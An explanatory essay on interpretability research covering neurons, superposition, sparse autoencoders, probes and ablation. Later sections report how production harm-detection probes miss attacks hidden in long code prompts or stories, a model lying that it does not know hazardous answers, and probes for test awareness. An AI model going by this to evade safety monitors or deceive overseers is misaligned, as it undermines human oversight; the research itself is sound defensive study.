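Even a neuron that looks simple can be misleading. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) read the sentences that most strongly activated particular neurons in BERT, an older Google language model. A neuron's top sentences from one dataset often had an obvious theme, but its top sentences from another dataset had a different one. Suppose a neuron responds to any narrow victory. Its top sentences would be about football in a collection of sports reports and about elections in political news, so a researcher who saw only the sports reports would label it a football neuron.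 Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list this result among the reasons why researchers moved away from neurons. They also mention that models seemed to represent a concept differently from layer to layer, and that facts seemed to be spread over many neurons.

### Three features in two neurons

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of activation across several neurons.

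Suppose a network has two neurons and needs to keep track of three features, "dog", "car" and "poem". It could use one neuron for dogs and the other for cars, but then it would have nowhere to put poems. Instead, it can give the features three directions, evenly spaced like the blades of a fan:

| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0 |
| car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| poem | −0.5 | −0.87 |

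To check for a feature, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's pair of numbers, adds the results and treats a negative total as zero. If the input contains only a car, the check for "car" gives (−0.5 × −0.5) + (0.87 × 0.87), which is 1 apart from rounding. The checks for "dog" and "poem" both give about −0.5, which becomes zero. The layer therefore recovers a single feature at full strength. If a dog and a car appear together, the activations add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and the checks for "dog" and "car" each give about 0.5, so both features look half as strong as they are. If all three appear, the activations cancel out and the layer detects none of them.

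This works well as long as the features rarely occur together. If each appears in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, only about 1 in 100 of the inputs that contain any of them contains more than one. The network can therefore store an extra feature with only occasional interference. But neuron 1 is hard to interpret, because cars and poems lower its activation by the same amount and have nothing in common.

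A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. With two neurons and two features, it could store "dog" as (0.71, 0.71) and "car" as (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons would respond to both features, although there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own and the features never interfere. With or without superposition, a researcher would do better to look for the directions that represent features than to study the neurons one at a time.

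### Training a sparse autoencoder

A real model has far too many directions for anyone to find them by eye. From 2023 many researchers looked for them with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. The procedure is as follows:

1. Researchers run the language model on a great deal of text and save the activations *x* at one place, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. The model itself stays as it is.
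2. The autoencoder turns *x* into a much longer list *f*, with one entry per feature: *f* = ReLU(*W*<sub>e</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>e</sub>). ReLU is the rule that replaces negative numbers by zero.
3. It then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list: *x̂* = *W*<sub>d</sub>*f* + *b*<sub>d</sub>. Each column of *W*<sub>d</sub> is the direction for one feature.
4. A loss function scores the attempt, and lower is better: *L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ|*f*<sub>i</sub>|.
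5. Training adjusts the tables *W* and the offsets *b* to lower the loss, over many saved activations.
6. Researchers, or another AI model, look at the texts that activate each feature most and give the feature a label.

The first term of the loss measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the originals. The second adds up the entries of *f* to discourage the autoencoder from using many features at once, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Researchers usually keep each column of *W*<sub>d</sub> at length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty just by shrinking *f* and lengthening the columns.

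The two-neuron example shows how the penalty can lead to the right directions. The activations for "car" are (−0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder that has learned the "car" direction can rebuild them from one feature at strength 1, for a penalty of λ × 1. An autoencoder that used the neurons' own directions would need 0.5 of one and 0.87 of the other, for a penalty of λ × 1.37. Both rebuild the activations exactly, so the first has the lower loss.

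Early results were encouraging. In a deliberately simple model with 512 neurons, researchers found a feature that seemed to represent God. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that tens of millions of dollars went into the field.

### Trouble with the learned features

The loss rewards short descriptions of the activations, whether or not they use the model's own units. In the example above, "dog" and "car" together give (0.5, 0.87), which also has length 1. If dogs and cars often appeared together, an autoencoder could learn a fourth direction for "dog and car", reducing the penalty for the pair from λ × 2 to λ × 1. A researcher would then find a "dog and car" feature that the network doesn't have.

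Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed how much the features can depend on chance. They trained autoencoders on the same data from the same model, changing only the random starting values. On one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with about 131,000 features each shared only about 30% of them. The other features may still be real if the model has many more than 131,000 and each autoencoder finds a different selection, but then no single autoencoder lists all the model's parts.

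The labels were also less reliable than they had seemed. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that a feature thought to mean "God" might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. As with the BERT neurons, the texts that activate a feature most may be unlike the other texts that activate it. Autoencoders can even find readable features in networks with random weights.

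The rebuilt activations also leave out things that the model uses. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated the effect of replacing a language model's activations at a single layer with the autoencoder's version. The model usually got worse at predicting text, falling to about the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that converting the loss in performance into computing power is hard to do well, though he thought the point seemed true.

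Tracing a computation from one feature to the next is also difficult. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a typical autoencoder feature combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own rule to account for, so a circuit made of such features can become too large to manage. They propose transcoders, which learn to imitate an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing its activations.

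In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that autoencoders had also given disappointing results on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A simple probe trained directly on the model's activations did very well, even on kinds of request it had not seen in training, and probes that used autoencoder features did worse. The team then gave autoencoders a lower priority. The result removes one practical reason for using autoencoders, but it doesn't show that their features were wrong, because a probe can succeed without revealing any of the model's parts.

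Some concepts may not have a direction. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes a network that had learned the position of a car on a hill. When researchers moved the activations in a straight line from one position to another, the output became garbled along the way, and sometimes the car jumped to a different place. The positions apparently lay along a curve, which a method that looks for directions would split into several pieces.

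### "Already clean"

By 2026 some researchers were looking at neurons again. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoder features, and they traced circuits using neurons.

Cammarata, who helped make the cat-and-car neuron famous, now works at Goodfire, a startup that studies the insides of AI models. In October, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the famous examples. Looking at the old images again, he noticed that the cat faces and car fronts share a V shape. The same neuron responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that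 the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

A new description of one neuron proves little, but Cammarata also ran experiments. The last layer of the original InceptionV1 had almost no neurons that he could interpret. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that engineers had since developed for other reasons. He found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks mix unrelated concepts because they run out of neurons, the smaller versions should have mixed more of them. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. These results are better evidence against superposition than the V shape is, at least for image models of this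 kind.

For language models, Cammarata relies on an audit of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B. He treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", and estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He attributes most of the apparent mixing to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's role expands during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes his example of another neuron, which responded mostly to "pr" but also to some Bengali and to strings of apparently random characters in web addresses. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found words with "pr".

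Cammarata also returned to GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7% figure. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons. But thezvi points out that the essay's 90% is not comparable with the old 1.7%, and the same is true of this 70%. The old figure counted neurons whose activations a short explanation could predict reasonably well, while the new ones count neurons or poles with one main meaning.

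Counting poles also makes a network look tidier. In the example with dogs, cars and poems, three of the four poles have a single meaning, even though the network stores three features in two neurons. So a high share of poles with a single meaning doesn't rule out superposition. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as "one thing". He thinks the exact number matters little compared with why things share a neuron.

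### The critics and two follow-up studies

According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nanda found the work interesting but objected to this flexibility. He thought that Cammarata defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the examples still looked polysemantic. He called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". His objection has force, because a definition that counts "iy" and "do it yourself" as one job makes it hard to say when a neuron has more than one.

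He also worried that researchers might understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. If researchers understand 97% of neurons and an output depends on 100 neurons picked at random, the chance that they understand all 100 is only about 5%.

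Others were harsher about the essay. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

In November, Goodfire published a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which partly answers the objection about looseness. Cammarata was among its authors. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and grouped each neuron's firings by which earlier neurons caused them and which later ones used the output, rather than relying only on whether the texts that activate the neuron look similar. Most neurons had one such group, or one that mattered far more than the others. The researchers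 accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Tigges and colleagues also tested how well written descriptions of the neurons predict their activations. Given a description, an AI judge could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a description that mentions Colorado rules out most random text. Passages about Utah would be harder to rule out. In a more demanding test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values that a model predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the reversible damage from ablating the neuron.

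Descriptions like these work best for strong activations. To show that the weak ones matter little, Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activations each time the model ran, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. But Bushnaq's point about autoencoders also applies here: a method could miss half of a model's features, or even 90%, and still change the loss only slightly. A rare but important behaviour could depend on what was removed. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replied to both Goodfire pieces that researchers took up this work partly to anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations. Tests on ordinary text provide little evidence about how a model will behave in those situations.

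Shone and Dunlap, whose study Anthropic published, asked what each neuron adds to the model's output. An MLP neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. To put that list into words, they used a lens that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to show which concepts a model is ready to express. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron adds "John". An automatic description of when the neuron fires did not mention the name.

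Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata's general view but answers a different question from his. The old complaint was that a neuron responds to cats in one picture and cars in another, and the John neuron does respond to unrelated texts. Shone and Dunlap show that such a neuron can still have a simple effect. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which weakens another old reason for rejecting neurons as the parts to study.

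*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that neurons chosen by their meaning generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind had found much the same problem with autoencoder features.

### A readable part and a cause

Even if Cammarata is right that nearly every neuron has a meaning people can state, a researcher who sees a "Texas" neuron active just before a model answers "Austin" would not know whether the model used it. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally stand for related concepts. So removing a neuron that is readable, active at the right moment and relevant to the question may not change the model's answer.

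## Does finding information inside a network show that the network uses it?

Most claims that a network contains some piece of information rest on probes, small classifiers that researchers train on the network's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) named the simplest version, the linear classifier probe.

### How a probe is trained and scored

A linear probe computes

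*p* = softmax(*Ah* + *b*)

*h* is the list of activations, *A* is a table with one row of numbers for each possible answer, and *b* holds one offset for each answer. To score an answer, the probe multiplies the activations by the numbers in that answer's row, then adds up the products and the offset. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For example, in a probe for the tense of a sentence, if *h* is (2, 1), the row for "past" is (1, 0), the row for "present" is (0, 1) and the offsets are zero, the scores are 2 and 1, and the probe gives "past" a probability of 73%. Training adjusts *A* and *b* to make the correct answers more probable. Researchers usually judge the probe by its accuracy on examples held back from training.

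Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. If 86% of the words in a dataset have the same label, a probe that always gave that label would be 86% accurate. Probes also do better than one might expect on networks with random weights. But even a perfect score on a fair test does not show whether the model uses what the probe found, because researchers train the probe separately from the model.

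A very small network shows that a unit can contain information without the output using that unit. The network has two inputs, which happen to be equal in all the data. Unit 1 copies the first input, unit 2 copies the second, and the output copies unit 1.

| Situation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| both inputs are 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| both inputs are 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both inputs are 1, researcher sets unit 2 to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
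| both inputs are 1, researcher sets unit 1 to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In a network where two units always agree on the available data but only unit 1 affects the output, a probe on unit 2 predicts the output perfectly, even though changing unit 2 does not change the output. More data of the same kind would not show which unit the network uses, because the units would still agree. To find out, the researcher has to edit a unit or find an input on which the two differ.

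### Has the probe learned the task itself?

Early critics worried about a different problem, that a powerful probe might learn the task from its own training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, an early language model. Their probes had to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison they made up a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary got a random label and kept it wherever it appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

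| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more complex probe was not meaningfully better at the real task, but it was much better at memorising. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second.

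*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this one. In English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, which makes the task unnaturally easy to memorise. Whether or not that objection holds, selectivity describes the probe rather than what the network uses, so a highly selective probe could still be reading unit 2.

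### Properties the task never needed

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence implied a second, contradicted it or did neither. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with any decision. They trained others on an ordinary sample of the same size. In one type of network, a probe recovered tense with 82.8% accuracy after the past-tense training and 82.9% after the ordinary training, compared with 50% for guessing.

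Much of this information came from outside the task. The networks started with a list of numbers for each word, which researchers had already trained on other text. When the networks had to learn these lists from scratch, the figures dropped to about 63% and 64%, which is still above chance and nearly the same whether or not tense was useful for the task.

They also tried an artificial task, deciding whether two strings of letters begin with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at random into half the strings, which had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" from the network's activations well above chance. Networks with fewer units kept less of this useless information, which suggests that a network with spare capacity may not discard it, and today's language models have a lot of capacity.

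### Erasing a property

If a model uses a property, erasing it from the activations should make the model worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a test. They trained a linear probe on BERT's final activations, removed the directions it relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did clearly better than always giving the commonest label. For one direction *w* of length 1, the removal is

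*h*′ = *h* − (*w* · *h*)*w*

They then passed the edited activations to the part of BERT that predicts words. In the main experiment, the input included the words BERT had to predict, and without the edits it predicted 94% of them correctly.

Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how accurately a probe could read a property and how much erasing it reduced BERT's accuracy, though six is a small number. One probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer, yet erasing this information only changed BERT's accuracy from 94.0% to 94.2%. A probe for dependency labels, which mark a word's grammatical role (such as subject or object), scored only 76%, but erasing those labels cut BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 7.1%. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an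 earlier layer, so the phrase result shows only that the computation after the erasure doesn't depend on them.

The drop in accuracy for dependency labels was large partly because erasing them took up to 738 directions out of lists of only 768 numbers. Removing as many directions at random brought accuracy down to 12.3%. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment, and accuracy fell even further after random removal (4.7%) than after targeted removal (8.7%). The paper also tested two gentler methods that remove only one direction per label, 41 in all. BERT's accuracy fell to 79.5% with one and 86.8% with the other, compared with about 94% after removing 41 random directions. BERT does seem to depend on information tied to grammatical roles, but with these methods the loss is 7 to 15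 percentage points instead of 87.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can rely on features that merely correlate with a property, even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Training tends to favour the features that separate the examples by the widest margin. In the two-unit network, a probe for the second input could use unit 2 alone, where the examples lie 1 apart. But a probe that weighs both units equally separates the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), which lie 1.41 apart, so training would tend to favour it.

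Suppose a researcher erases the direction that this second probe uses. The activations (1, 1) become (0, 0), and the output changes from 1 to 0. She would wrongly conclude that the network uses the second input. The erasure can also remove too little. If only the second input is on, (0, 1) becomes (−0.5, 0.5). Unit 2 still carries information about the second input, and now unit 1 does too, so the network responds to an input that it used to ignore. In experiments on text classifiers, Kumar and colleagues found that erasure destroyed more useful information as the correlation grew stronger, until the classifiers performed no better than chance.

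In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) replied that the worst of these problems come from deleting a property, and that researchers can switch it to another value instead. They gave BERT sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door" and edited the activations to make the subject plural. Separate probes checked whether the subject's number had changed and whether the number of "keys" had stayed the same. No method did both well at every layer, but every method that switched the value was more reliable than the ones that deleted it. Their check itself relies on probes and covers only two properties, so it could miss damage to others.

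### Two features for "green"

The same gap appears with learned features, which have replaced single neurons in much recent work. In a preliminary Anthropic note in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) describe two features that were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Both responded to text about green, and both directly raised the scores of green-related words. Turning one down changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but turning the other down had no effect.

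The two features had different effects because they influenced different later features. The one that changed the answer fed into features for naming colours. The one that looked inactive fed into features for the colour codes that web designers use. When Goel and colleagues asked for the code for green, turning down this second feature changed the answer to the code for blue, so the model does use it, but for a different question.

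They also tested whether knowing a feature's downstream connections helps predict its effect. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt, and had the model Claude Opus 4.7 rank them. On their scale, 0 is a perfect ranking and guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457, barely better than guessing, when given only the texts that most activate each feature. Adding the words each feature promotes gave 0.446, adding the downstream features instead gave 0.381, and using all three gave 0.355. Ten groups is thin evidence, and the best score is still poor, but the results suggest that the usual practice of labelling a feature by the texts that activate it reveals little about its effect.

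Other studies of Google's Gemma models had similar results. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that features chosen for what activates them steered a model's text relatively poorly, even when they looked relevant, and that features chosen for their effect on the output did much better. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found a signal for whether earlier gains or losses had been realised. The signal could also be read on new prompts, but pushing the activations along it did not reliably change the model's choices about risk.

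Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found that a probe for truth relied on some features that also affected the model's answers and others that mattered mainly to the probe. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer falsely about factual statements, then removed features to see how many answers flipped. Removing 16 features that mattered to both the probe and the answer flipped 13% of answers, compared with 6% for 16 that mattered mainly to the probe and 1% for random ones. In five repeats with somewhat larger sets, the gap narrowed to 10.5% against 5.9%. The features that mattered mainly to the probe therefore had some effect on the answers, but were a poor guide to what the model used.

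### Thoughts that look like a search

Some experimental models reason without writing out their steps, by feeding their internal lists of numbers back in as "latent thoughts" before answering. Researchers decoded these thoughts in a model called Coconut and found what looked like a search. On puzzles that require following links from one item to another, the thoughts seemed to hold several possible paths at first and later narrow to the right one.

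Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, built a version of Coconut with the same training schedule but with fixed placeholders instead of the fed-back thoughts. This version showed the same pattern, so the pattern cannot be a sign of the feedback. They then removed the thoughts from Coconut altogether. Its accuracy on the link puzzles barely changed, from 98.0% to 97.8%, but on arithmetic problems it fell from 35.7% to 7.7%.

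The thoughts can affect Coconut's answers on the link puzzles, although the model doesn't need them. When Aswal and colleagues strongly amplified certain directions in the thoughts, the answers flipped far more often than when they amplified random directions. The models were small and trained for one task at a time, so the results don't settle how a larger model would use such thoughts. They do show that a pattern researchers could decode, and that fitted a sensible theory, was poor evidence for that theory.

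### What a probe is good for

A probe, like a barometer's needle, can be a good detector without explaining anything, which is all people need for many purposes. Sharkey and colleagues also accept probes in research as a source of hypotheses to confirm by experiment. Probes take very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. Google DeepMind uses them in Gemini to spot requests for help with cyberattacks, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

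A detector that relies on a correlation can fail if the correlation breaks. The probe on unit 2 is perfect until someone supplies two different inputs. Kramár and colleagues found that a standard linear probe missed 14% of harmful requests in short prompts, but 99% of those in very long prompts filled with computer code. This probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a short request in a long prompt hardly changes the average. Probes that look for the highest-scoring stretch of text instead missed only about 2–5%. But one design that missed none of the long attacks also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, and the probe the team selected still missed 42% of attacks disguised as part of a story.

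The problem is harder in lie detection. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) examined cases in which Llama-3.3-70B denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests had shown that it knew. Given one such lie and one honest reply, a standard probe from an existing benchmark scored the lie higher only 12% of the time, when chance would give 50%. They also tried directions based on the model playing deceptive and honest characters, but these mainly tracked the wording of a denial. When every reply was the same sentence, "I do not know the answer", their main role-play directions did no better on Llama than random ones. A direction that contrasted answerable questions with unanswerable ones separated lies from honest denials on two of four models, and narrowly on a third.

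Even the choice of training prompts can decide the result. Several groups have compared a model's activations on prompts that announce a test with those on ordinary prompts, looking for a direction that shows whether the model recognises it is being tested. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and tried all 36 pairings on four sizes of the same model. Changing only the wording of the ordinary prompts moved the correlation between model size and the probe's score from +0.94 to −0.82. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in the scores. The models may well represent being tested, but scores from one pair of prompts aren't enough to compare them.

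Some probes still work when conditions change. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that they work on a given prompt even if the model runs at a different numerical precision from the one used in training. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested a probe that detects a model's mistakes in tracking who has which obligation in a text. The probe did better than the model's own confidence on all six models tested, even with new vocabulary, new filler text or more distractions. With two of these changes at once, it still did better on five of the six.

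## Does removing or replacing a part show what the part does?

A probe can find information in a network that the network never uses. To learn what the network does use, researchers overwrite some of its activations and look for a change in the output. This is an experiment in the interventionist sense, but the result depends on the replacement values and on how the rest of the network responds.

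### Three ways to remove a neuron

Later layers always read some number from a neuron, so "removing" it really means giving it a different activation. Suppose that a model judges statements, and that one of its neurons has an activation of 3 when the statement is true and 1 when it is false. Researchers commonly choose between three replacements:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, to show how the model behaves when the neuron contributes nothing.
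- Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over many texts, here 2. The neuron still contributes its usual amount but no longer distinguishes true from false.
- Resampling ablation copies in the activation from another text, here 3 or 1, to show whether it matters which text the activation came from.

Zero ablation looks like the purest form of removal, but in this example it is the most misleading. The value 0 is further from 3 than 1 is, so later layers may treat it as a strong sign that the statement is false. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such replacements on one scale. They compare a statement with a twin of the opposite truth value. If the neuron's activations for the two are *a* and *a*′, with midpoint *m*, then writing in the value *v* gives a dose of

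λ = 2(*v* − *m*) / (*a* − *a*′)

A dose of +1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal, and −1 is the signal for the opposite statement. For a true statement in the example, zero ablation gives 2(0 − 2)/(3 − 1) = −2, which is twice the signal for "false". For a false statement it gives +2, so "removing" the neuron would make the model more certain of its verdict. Mean ablation gives 0 here, but with real data the average only roughly matches the midpoint of each pair.

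Activation patching is a more deliberate form of replacement. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model:

1. Run it on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" and record the output.
3. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" again, but overwrite one component's activation with the one saved in step 1.

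If the model outputs "Paris" in the third run but not in the second, the component carries something that distinguishes the two prompts. Researchers then repeat the third run for every other component. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro did this with a network that classifies sounds in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026). They copied MLP activations from a run on the sound of a vacuum cleaner into a run on the sound of rain. Patching only the first MLP raised the score for "vacuum cleaner" from 0.002 to 7.753 and changed the classification, but so did patching only the second or only the third. Since each was enough on its own, none of them is the only source of the answer.

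### When either part is enough, and when both are needed

Two tiny networks, each with two units and one output, show how misleading such results can be. The first outputs 1 if either unit is on (a logical OR), and the second outputs 1 only if both are on (a logical AND).

| Test | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| both units are on, and the researcher switches one off | output stays 1 | output falls to 0 |
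| both units are off, and the researcher switches one on | output rises to 1 | output stays 0 |

In the OR network, the two units together produce the whole output, but removing either one leaves it unchanged because the output is overdetermined. In the AND network, removing either unit destroys the output, so a researcher who credits each unit with the loss it causes would assign 200% of the output in total.

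Switching units on gives the opposite result, with full credit for both units under OR and none under AND. Ablation therefore tends to miss parts that can replace each other, and patching good activations into a bad run tends to miss parts that only work together. Using both methods distinguishes the two networks. The Shapley values that Fakhar and Hilgetag used would divide the credit fairly but would not distinguish the networks, because each unit would get half the credit in both.

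Researchers could also remove parts in groups but, as with Fakhar and Hilgetag's lesions, there are soon too many combinations to try them all.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Language models contain parts that can replace each other. GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and three "name movers" copy the remaining name to the end of the text. The researchers measured success by the margin, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

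Zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a fixed offset. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced each head's output with its average over sentences built the same way but with three unrelated names. This average preserves the fact that the head supplies a name, but not which name.

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the margin fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to copy the name, and the researchers labelled the eight strongest "backup name movers". In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured a somewhat larger loss of about 11% (0.28 out of a margin of 2.57). When they removed the backups as well, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects.

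Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They removed whole layers, one at a time, while the model completed 1,209 factual prompts. For each layer they compared the direct effect, which is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's preferred word, with the total effect of removing it. The total effect was often much smaller than the direct effect, which is surprising because removing a layer can also disrupt later ones. For attention layers in the middle of the model, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the loss, so a layer that contributed 10 points would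 appear to contribute only about 3.

After an ablation, McGrath and colleagues saw a later attention layer contribute more than before, which fits the idea of a backup. They also saw late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading word, lower it less. The second change doesn't require a repair mechanism. If an MLP always subtracts part of what earlier layers add, it will subtract less when they add less.

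Ahmad and colleagues argue that most apparent self-repair is of this second kind, in which deleting the main neurons removes opposition that was already present. In each of four models, they found one or two neurons that carry just over half of the model's verdict on whether a statement is true, and they varied this signal gradually instead of deleting it. A backup that activates only after a failure should contribute nothing new until the signal is nearly gone. But for 68 of the 81 later components they tested, the contribution changed almost linearly with the signal. Lines fitted at three signal levels predicted the contribution at two others, with a typical error of 9% of its range. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B-it worked against the verdict in normal runs, with a contribution of −2.1, which rose to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the signal.

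Gong and colleagues instead treat backups as dormant. They proved that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every test of single components on the intact model. Their method therefore removes the known name mover heads first, ablates each of the other heads in turn, and ranks them by how much their effect has grown compared with the intact model. Given one of the documented backups and one other head, it ranked the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When three unrelated heads that did similar damage were removed instead, the figure was 40%, so the backups compensate for these name movers in particular.

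Both accounts may be partly right. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers removed ten heads from a small model one at a time. The backup heads contributed more, while the heads that make the likely next word less likely lost almost all of their effect. Ahmad and colleagues tested mainly one true-or-false task, though seven of the ten heads they could test in the "Mary" circuit also followed their straight-line rule. Under either account, a small effect from removing one part is weak evidence that the part is unimportant.

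### Finding a fact and editing a fact

ROME, an influential editing method, was built on the idea that if patching shows where a model stores a fact, it makes sense to edit the model there. Its developers used causal tracing, a form of patching that adds random noise to the subject of a sentence until the model no longer gives the correct answer, then restores activations layer by layer to see which ones recover it. The early-to-middle MLPs had the largest effect on average, so the developers edited weights there, and the edits worked.

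Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the tracing result for a fact predicts how well the fact can be edited. They traced 652 facts that the language model GPT-J knew and used ROME to overwrite each one at various layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result for that fact and layer raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect at that layer (a correlation of −0.13).

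ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. That high success rate is also a reason not to treat a successful edit as confirming where the old answer came from, since an edit somewhere else would very likely have worked too. An edit can change the model's answer at a place the old answer didn't come from. Hase and colleagues also tried four other versions of the editing task. Tracing predicted success in the one they had designed to resemble tracing, but the choice of layer still mattered far more.

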